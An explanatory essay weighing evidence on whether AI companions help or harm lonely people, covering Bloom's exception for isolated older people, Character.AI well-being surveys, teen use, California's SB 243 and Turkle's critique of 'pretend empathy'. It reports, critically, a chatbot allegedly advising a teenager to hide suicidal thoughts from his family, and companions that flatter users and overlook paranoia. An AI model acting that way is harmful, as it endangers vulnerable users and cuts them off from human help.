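In 2021, Valerie Jones and colleagues reported on 16 people aged 75 or over who lived alone in an independent-living facility and were given an Amazon Echo, a speaker that answers spoken questions. Their loneliness fell over the first four weeks. There was no comparison group, so the Echo, the novelty of a new gadget or the researchers' attention could have caused the drop. The Echo of that time also couldn't hold much of a conversation.

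New York State has given hundreds of older people ElliQ, a tabletop robot that starts conversations and suggests activities. In 2023 the state's Office for the Aging announced a 95% reduction in loneliness among users. That figure, which would be astonishing for any treatment, came from asking users how they were getting on, again with no comparison group. People who disliked ElliQ could give it back, and those who kept it may have wanted to please the people who provided it. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot, probably the same scheme, in which nearly 1,000 older adults took part and loneliness declined. The bioethicist Nancy Berlinger told Fortune that talking to a chatbot won't replace the richness of relationships, "but it's not nothing".

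Bloom's exception requires only Berlinger's modest claim. But a fair test would randomly give companions to some isolated older people and not to others, and follow both groups for at least several months. Researchers would count visits and phone calls as well as measure loneliness. The trials with students and healthy adults can't replace this test, because the main harm they suggest is lost contact with other people, and someone who has no visitors has very little contact to lose.

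### The most isolated users

The finding that looks worst for Bloom's exception comes from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, which Nature Human Behaviour published in August 2026 as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*. They surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters, and analysed conversations that 237 of them shared. About 12% of those surveyed said companionship was their main reason for using the app, though half described their chatbot as something like a friend or partner.

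People who used the app mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users, on a measure that covered loneliness, mood, life satisfaction and social support. The gap was wider among those who used the app intensively or told it more about themselves. Between people, by contrast, confiding in someone tends to go with feeling better. Both patterns disappeared, however, when the researchers identified companionship from users' descriptions of their chatbots instead of their stated reason for using the app.

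Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026), the university's account of the research, says that users with limited social networks felt lonelier after seeking emotional support from chatbots. The paper doesn't support this. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure loneliness before and after the conversations, and they found no evidence that companionship was more strongly linked to low well-being among people with fewer friends and relatives to turn to. A further test indicated that any such difference was negligible.

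In the study, people with smaller networks were more likely to use Character.AI for companionship and disclosed more to it. They also had lower well-being on average, whatever they used the app for. Heavy use was associated with higher well-being overall, and this link was, if anything, stronger among people with few contacts. These findings don't show that companions are good for isolated people, but they also fall far short of showing that isolated people suffer most.

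Even the link between companionship and low well-being doesn't show that companions cause harm. People who call a crisis line are unhappier than people who don't, but that doesn't mean the crisis line made them unhappy. The most revealing conversations on Character.AI were often about distress, and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. People in that state had reasons to be unhappy before they opened the app, and those reasons may have led them to open it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this explanation.

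The same team surveyed the users again about a year later for *Living with AI Companions* (2026). Of the 1,182 people who took the first survey, 439 answered the second. Those who were more engaged with their chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. But earlier chatbot use didn't directly predict later well-being, and the indirect effects were tiny. The researchers measured in-person contact only at the second survey, so they can't tell whether using chatbots led people to see friends less or whether people turned to chatbots because they were already seeing friends less.

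If companions do lower well-being, whether Bloom's exception still holds depends on how they do it. If they take time away from other people, it holds, because the exception is for people who have almost nobody to spend time with. But the harm might instead come from confiding in something that can't confide back, or from going over the same troubles every night with a listener that never gets tired of them. In that case, companions would also hurt the people Bloom most wants to help, and probably hurt them more, since they have the most to confide and nobody to interrupt them. The existing studies can't separate these possibilities, and Dunn says nobody yet knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people.

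In September 2026, Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan argued in *How AI companions could deepen social inequality* that well-connected people will use companions to rehearse a hard conversation or get through a bad evening, while isolated people will use them instead of human company and gradually lose their social skills. The paper offers a framework for organising existing evidence and reports no new experiment. Its argument fits the finding that people with small networks are more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, but De Freitas's lonelier participants got more relief than less lonely ones.

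*The Loneliness Divide* (SmarterArticles, 2026) traces the "rich-get-richer" idea to early internet research by Robert Kraut, who is also a co-author of Zhang and Zhao. In 1998, Kraut's team found that new internet users became slightly lonelier and more depressed. By 2002, most of that effect had faded among the same households. In a second sample, people with plenty of social support did better the more they used the internet, while people with little support did worse. Early results about AI companions could change in the same way as people get used to them, though the internet of the 1990s, unlike AI companions, put lonely people in touch with other people.

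### Teenagers

Bloom worries most about the young, who have taken up companions quickly. A 2025 survey by Common Sense Media found that about three quarters of American teenagers had used one, and more than half used one at least a few times a month. Only 12% of them used companions for emotional or mental health support, so most teenagers who try one aren't doing it to relieve loneliness. Laine Perfas (2026), in *When lonely hearts turn to AI*, cites a study in which more than a quarter of American adults, and nearly 40% of those under fifty, used chatbots for personal, emotional or social purposes.

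We can learn little about teenagers from the trials. The MIT and OpenAI trial excluded anyone under 18, and the Character.AI users in the Stanford surveys were adults. Li's first-year students were the closest in age, and for them a companion worked about as well as a diary. But Bloom fears that a child who always has a companion will never learn to put up with other people, and that could take years to show. Li's trial can't test this, because it lasted two weeks and the students had already spent eighteen years learning to deal with other people.

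## How did people respond, and where does Sherry Turkle disagree?

Few people published rebuttals of Bloom's essay. Most of the response came in interviews, where journalists and podcast hosts questioned Bloom and he extended his argument.

The psychiatrist John Oldham (2025) replied two weeks after the essay appeared. In *Loneliness and the AI Companion*, he asked which personalities a companion might help or harm. People with what he calls a Solitary style are comfortable alone and may not need one. He thinks those with a Sensitive style, who avoid others because they worry about "not measuring up", are the most likely to benefit. But he warns that relying on a companion too much could make them lonelier and more avoidant. Oldham gives no data, but if he is right, some of the people who get the most comfort from a companion also face the most risk from using one, and Bloom's sorting by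 age and circumstances wouldn't identify them.

Last Week's New Yorker Review (2025), an independent newsletter about the magazine, called the essay "limp and gormless". Its best objection is that Bloom criticises chatbots for flattery yet assumes that flattery will cure loneliness, as if people felt uncared for only because no one flattered them. Later trials give this objection some support. In Li's study, even a caring chatbot reduced loneliness no more than a daily journal did.

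### Suicides linked to chatbots

In the two months after the essay, news reports linked chatbots to suicide and delusion. The writer Laura Reiley revealed that her daughter Sophie had confided in an AI therapist called Harry before taking her own life. The parents of Adam, a California teenager, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his suicide. An interviewer raised both cases in Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025) and asked Bloom how alarmed people should be.

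"Maybe less alarmed than we are," he said. He thought the chatbot had answered Sophie much as he would have hoped, since it urged her to reach out to someone right away, but he didn't know whether it should also have raised an alarm. Adam's case did alarm him, because the chatbot had reportedly advised the boy to hide his suicidal thoughts from his family, and he wanted that fixed immediately. But he said we should ask whether people kill themselves more often after talking to a chatbot than after talking to a therapist, a mother or a best friend. He thought it was wrong to ask whether this ever happens, just as it is wrong to ask whether self-driving cars ever kill anyone.

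Bloom is right that individual cases can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good. Eagleman mentions a Stanford study in which 3% of respondents said an AI companion had stopped their suicidal thoughts. That figure is self-reported, but news coverage has gaps too, because newspapers are unlikely to report a suicide that was prevented.

The comparison with cars leaves out what Reiley feared most. She wrote that companions may make it easier to avoid telling other people about the hardest things. A self-driving car replaces a human driver on the same journey, but a chatbot can give a suicidal woman flawless advice and still be the reason her mother never finds out. To detect this harm, researchers would need to compare people who use chatbots with similar people who don't, rather than compare individual conversations. The comparison is different again for the isolated people in Bloom's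 exception, because they have no therapist, mother or best friend to talk to.

### Being chosen and mattering

Theater of War on the Radio, a live event at the Brooklyn Academy of Music in May 2026, was about the essay. Bloom discussed it the same day in WNYC's *The Value of Loneliness and the Pull of AI*.

In July 2026, in "Artificial Intimacy", an episode of Sam Harris's podcast, Bloom developed his earlier point that a chatbot doesn't choose its user's company. Borrowing an idea from the philosopher Rebecca Goldstein, he said that loneliness means not mattering to anyone. A person who talks to you gives up time they could have spent elsewhere. Harris added that attention is valuable because it is scarce, and a chatbot's attention is unlimited. In the film *Her*, which Bloom often cites, the hero is shocked to learn that the AI he loves is talking to thousands of other people and is in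 love with hundreds of them.

The psychologist Clay Routledge (2026), in *I've spent 25 years studying loneliness*, makes a similar argument without mentioning Bloom. He says that people feel they matter when others need them, which helps explain why someone can be lonely among kind, supportive people. Chatbots, he says, don't need us. Li had explained the chatbot Sam's poor results in a similar way.

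Bloom also told Harris that a good AI companion for isolated old people would be "a cure for a terrible disease", which is hard to reconcile with the idea of mattering. If loneliness means not mattering to anyone, a companion can dull the pain but not cure it, so his comparison with opiates is more accurate.

Bloom also sounded more relaxed about everyday use than he had in the essay. He told Harris that he knows people who talk to a chatbot about their marriages at two in the morning, and that he thinks such conversations mostly do people good. In the essay, he had found it reassuring that users can ask for less flattery, but he joked to Harris that he had turned off his own chatbot's flattery and turned it back on after a month because he liked hearing how smart he was. If a psychologist who has written about the dangers of flattery turns it back on after a month, most teenagers probably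 won't leave it off for longer.

He had recently given a TED talk on the subject, which he expected to come out a couple of months after the podcast. In Big Think's *The psychology of solitude, perversion, and AI companionship*, he also corrects the essay's picture of loneliness as mainly a problem of old age, saying it is most severe among adolescents and the very old. He agrees with the journalist Derek Thompson that Americans are spending much more time alone but not necessarily feeling lonelier. If so, surveys that measure only loneliness could miss much of how AI companions affect people's social lives.

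### Would governments restrict companions?

In the conversation with Eagleman, released on September 29, 2025, Bloom predicted that there would be no legislation because people want chatbots too much. Two weeks later, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots. New York had passed one earlier that year.

SB 243 took effect in January 2026. Companies must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

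Taken literally, Bloom's prediction was wrong. But he was imagining a much stricter law, under which a man of Eagleman's age with plenty of friends could talk to a companion for only half an hour a day unless a doctor prescribed more. SB 243 doesn't limit anyone's time with a companion. The day Newsom signed it, he vetoed a tougher bill on children's use of companions, saying it might amount to a total ban for minors.

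Bloom's reasoning is weaker for teenagers than for adults. Many people want AI companions, but many people also want opiates, and governments restrict those. The maker of Character.AI ended open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025, so limits on young users are at least possible. The three-hour reminder does little to prevent the harm Bloom describes, since a teenager could talk to a companion for two hours every evening and never see it.

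### The objection that nobody is there

In the essay, Bloom takes up the journalist Oliver Burkeman's objection that it is hard to see how you could have a relationship with a chatbot if it isn't conscious, since nobody would be there to hear you or feel anything about you. Bloom also cites the letter by Shteynberg and colleagues, who imagine the despair of people who discover that the source of their joy and belonging never existed.

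Bloom accepts the premise. He told Nautilus that there is "nobody home" in a chatbot, and that wiping out every chatbot in the world would be wrong only because it would make some people sad. He answers partly with a prediction, writing that most of us can still see the code beneath the mask but that the imitation may soon be good enough for almost everyone. He also told Nautilus that chatbots only have to act as if they had kindness and humour to appeal as close companions.

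This explains why people will want AI companions, but it doesn't answer Burkeman's question of whether users have a relationship with them. Bloom's better reply is that comfort can be worth having without a relationship. The despair that Shteynberg and colleagues describe also seems unlikely to be common, since most users know from the start that they are talking to a machine. It is more plausible for someone with dementia, who might repeatedly forget this and find out again.

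### Turkle's case against artificial intimacy

Sherry Turkle, an MIT professor who trained as a clinical psychologist, thinks that knowing you are talking to a machine does little to protect you. She has studied people's feelings about computers since the late 1970s. Her *Alone Together* (2011) dealt with social robots and life online. She returned to the subject in *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI* (2025), an online preface to an earlier book, and in *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a book that shares its title with Harris's episode. She and Bloom don't appear to have debated each other, so their disagreement has to be pieced together from their separate writings and interviews.

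Turkle calls the chatbot's use of the word "I" the "original sin" of artificial intimacy, her name for relationships with machines that act as if they care. In *Artificial Intimacy*, an essay on the book, Jeannette Cooperman (2026) explains that a driver who names a car projects a personality onto it, whereas a chatbot itself behaves like a person who cares. Turkle describes an eight-year-old in Chicago who uses the same phone to talk to his grandparents in China and to ChatGPT, and thinks of them as the same kind of thing.

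Her second objection is to what she calls "pretend empathy". For Turkle, empathy means putting yourself in someone's place, caring about what happens to them and committing yourself to stay. A chatbot can produce empathetic words, but she says that when you walk away, it doesn't care whether you cook dinner or kill yourself.

In Kelly Hayes's *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are* (2026), Turkle says that for many people this pretence has become "empathy enough". She says they then start to judge friends and family by what a chatbot can deliver, and find fault with people who aren't always supportive. Inzlicht and colleagues raised the same possibility in 2024, but Turkle thinks it is already happening.

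Two of Turkle's own experiences show that knowing a chatbot's limits can do little to reduce its appeal. In 2024 she demonstrated ChatGPT's voice at a college reunion and warned her classmates that chatbots cannot know or hear anyone. Over the following days, they asked her to help them install it. In *How Computers Reprogrammed Our Inner Lives*, Jimmy So (2026) recounts how Turkle later had ChatGPT play her mother, who died in 1968. The replies were full of clichés and she knew that nobody was there, but she couldn't look away and asked it why her mother had left her father.

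If Turkle is right, the disclosure that SB 243 requires will do little, because a companion can remind a teenager that it is an AI and go on saying "I missed you". Her evidence comes mostly from interviews and observation, though, which are good for showing how someone comes to feel that a chatbot cares but can't show how often this happens. Perry's experiment with AI replies also suggests that whether people believe a human is there still makes some difference.

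### What Turkle and Bloom agree on

Bloom and Turkle agree on most of what is wrong with AI companions. Both deny that a chatbot has a mind, and both think people need friction, meaning the disagreements and demands that come with other people. Bloom values friction mainly because it corrects us. Turkle adds that working through differences makes us better at understanding people, and that civil society suffers when we avoid it.

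Turkle and Bloom also agree about flattery. Turkle writes that chatbots soothe bad feelings and affirm the user, and that those optimised for empathy and engagement did the most harm in the cases she examined, because they overlooked paranoia and disordered thinking. This bears on Bloom's question about suicide, since a chatbot's record may depend on how comforting its makers tried to make it. Companions for lonely people are likely to be among the more comforting ones.

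Bloom and Turkle both worry most about the young. Turkle fears that children who grow up with a perfect listener always available won't learn to give anything back, and she reports teachers' accounts of pupils who can't put themselves in another child's place. These accounts are suggestive, but they don't show how much of the problem is due to chatbots rather than phones or the pandemic.

Turkle often argues against people far more enthusiastic than Bloom. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, told her in 2023 that people would have little need to talk to each other in future, because a chatbot would know everything the greatest therapists had ever said. Bloom would reject that as firmly as Turkle does. In Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn’t actual, especially when it comes to friends* (2023), she accepts machines that clean houses or help to read scans, but firmly opposes machines that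 offer friendship.

### The robot seal

Their clearest disagreement is about isolated older people. Turkle saw an early version of Bloom's exception in nursing homes that used Paro, a robotic baby seal that moves and purrs when held or spoken to. Many residents grew attached to Paro and told it their life stories. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *Is Robot Love Better Than No Love?* (2011), Turkle says that an observer can feel pleased that old people are talking, or feel that something is wrong because they are lavishing affection on nothing.

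Turkle feels the second. In the London Review of Books (2006), she writes about an old woman whose son had chosen to stop seeing her and who took comfort from the robot Paro. Turkle writes that Paro "understood nothing", but the woman felt understood because it did things like making eye contact, which people instinctively take as signs of a relationship.

Bloom compares AI companions to pets. When an audience raised the same comparison with Turkle in 2006, she answered that a dog doesn't say "I love you", and that she wasn't sure what a dog can sense but knew that the robot seal Paro sensed nothing (MIT News, 2006). Her first point is stronger, because a dog doesn't falsely claim to understand its owner's grief. But that point doesn't show that a grieving woman would be better off without the robot. Turkle would also have to show that the deception harms the woman or that something better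 is available.

She has some evidence for the second possibility. The Humanist's *Paro the Robotic Seal* quotes her account of watching, with her students, as a nursing-home resident talked to Paro. The people around the woman could have understood her story, but they stepped back and cheered her on as she told it to a machine. The robot gave them a reason not to listen themselves, and Turkle understandably found this "profoundly depressing" in retrospect.

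Bloom's exception covers only people who have no one, so this resident wouldn't qualify. But somebody has to check whether a person has no one, and Turkle's story suggests that a busy care home might not. Harris recalls Paro as little more than a stuffed animal that blinked, and marvels that lonely people can now have an endlessly patient conversationalist. This progress sharpens the disagreement, because a companion that talks well is a much better remedy than Paro in Bloom's view but a much more effective deception in Turkle's.

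### Is "better than nothing" a fair test?

Turkle has objected to this test for more than a decade. In Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014), she describes a pattern she calls "from better than nothing to better than anything". People first say that nobody is available to work in nursing homes, so a robot would be better than nothing. Then they list the robot's advantages over people. Her examples in The New York Times in 2018 were that it won't abandon you, or get sick and die.

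Bloom's own work shows traces of this. He defends AI companions for people who have nobody, but he summarises the 2024 article as arguing that AI might in some ways be better company than many real people. He knows the danger but treats it as a temptation for users, while Turkle thinks the people who plan and pay for care will give in to it too.

Turkle also rejects treating the shortage of people to provide care as a given. In Samantha Laine Perfas's *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What’s the harm?* (2026), she says that of course there aren't enough people if you take away the funding and build data centres instead. She blames a lack of imagination and political will, and accuses the technology industry of making loneliness worse and then selling a cure for it. She doesn't find it dignified to leave people alone talking to something that isn't there, whereas Bloom thinks it would be monstrous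 to take their AI companions away.

Comparing an AI companion with no company at all is fair for someone who will otherwise spend this evening in silence, and Turkle offers that person nothing in the meantime. But a council or care company shouldn't use that comparison to set next year's budget, because the lack of company is then partly its own choice. Requiring care homes that buy companions to keep up their spending on visits and outings would answer much of Turkle's objection, and Bloom's argument gives him no reason to oppose such a rule.
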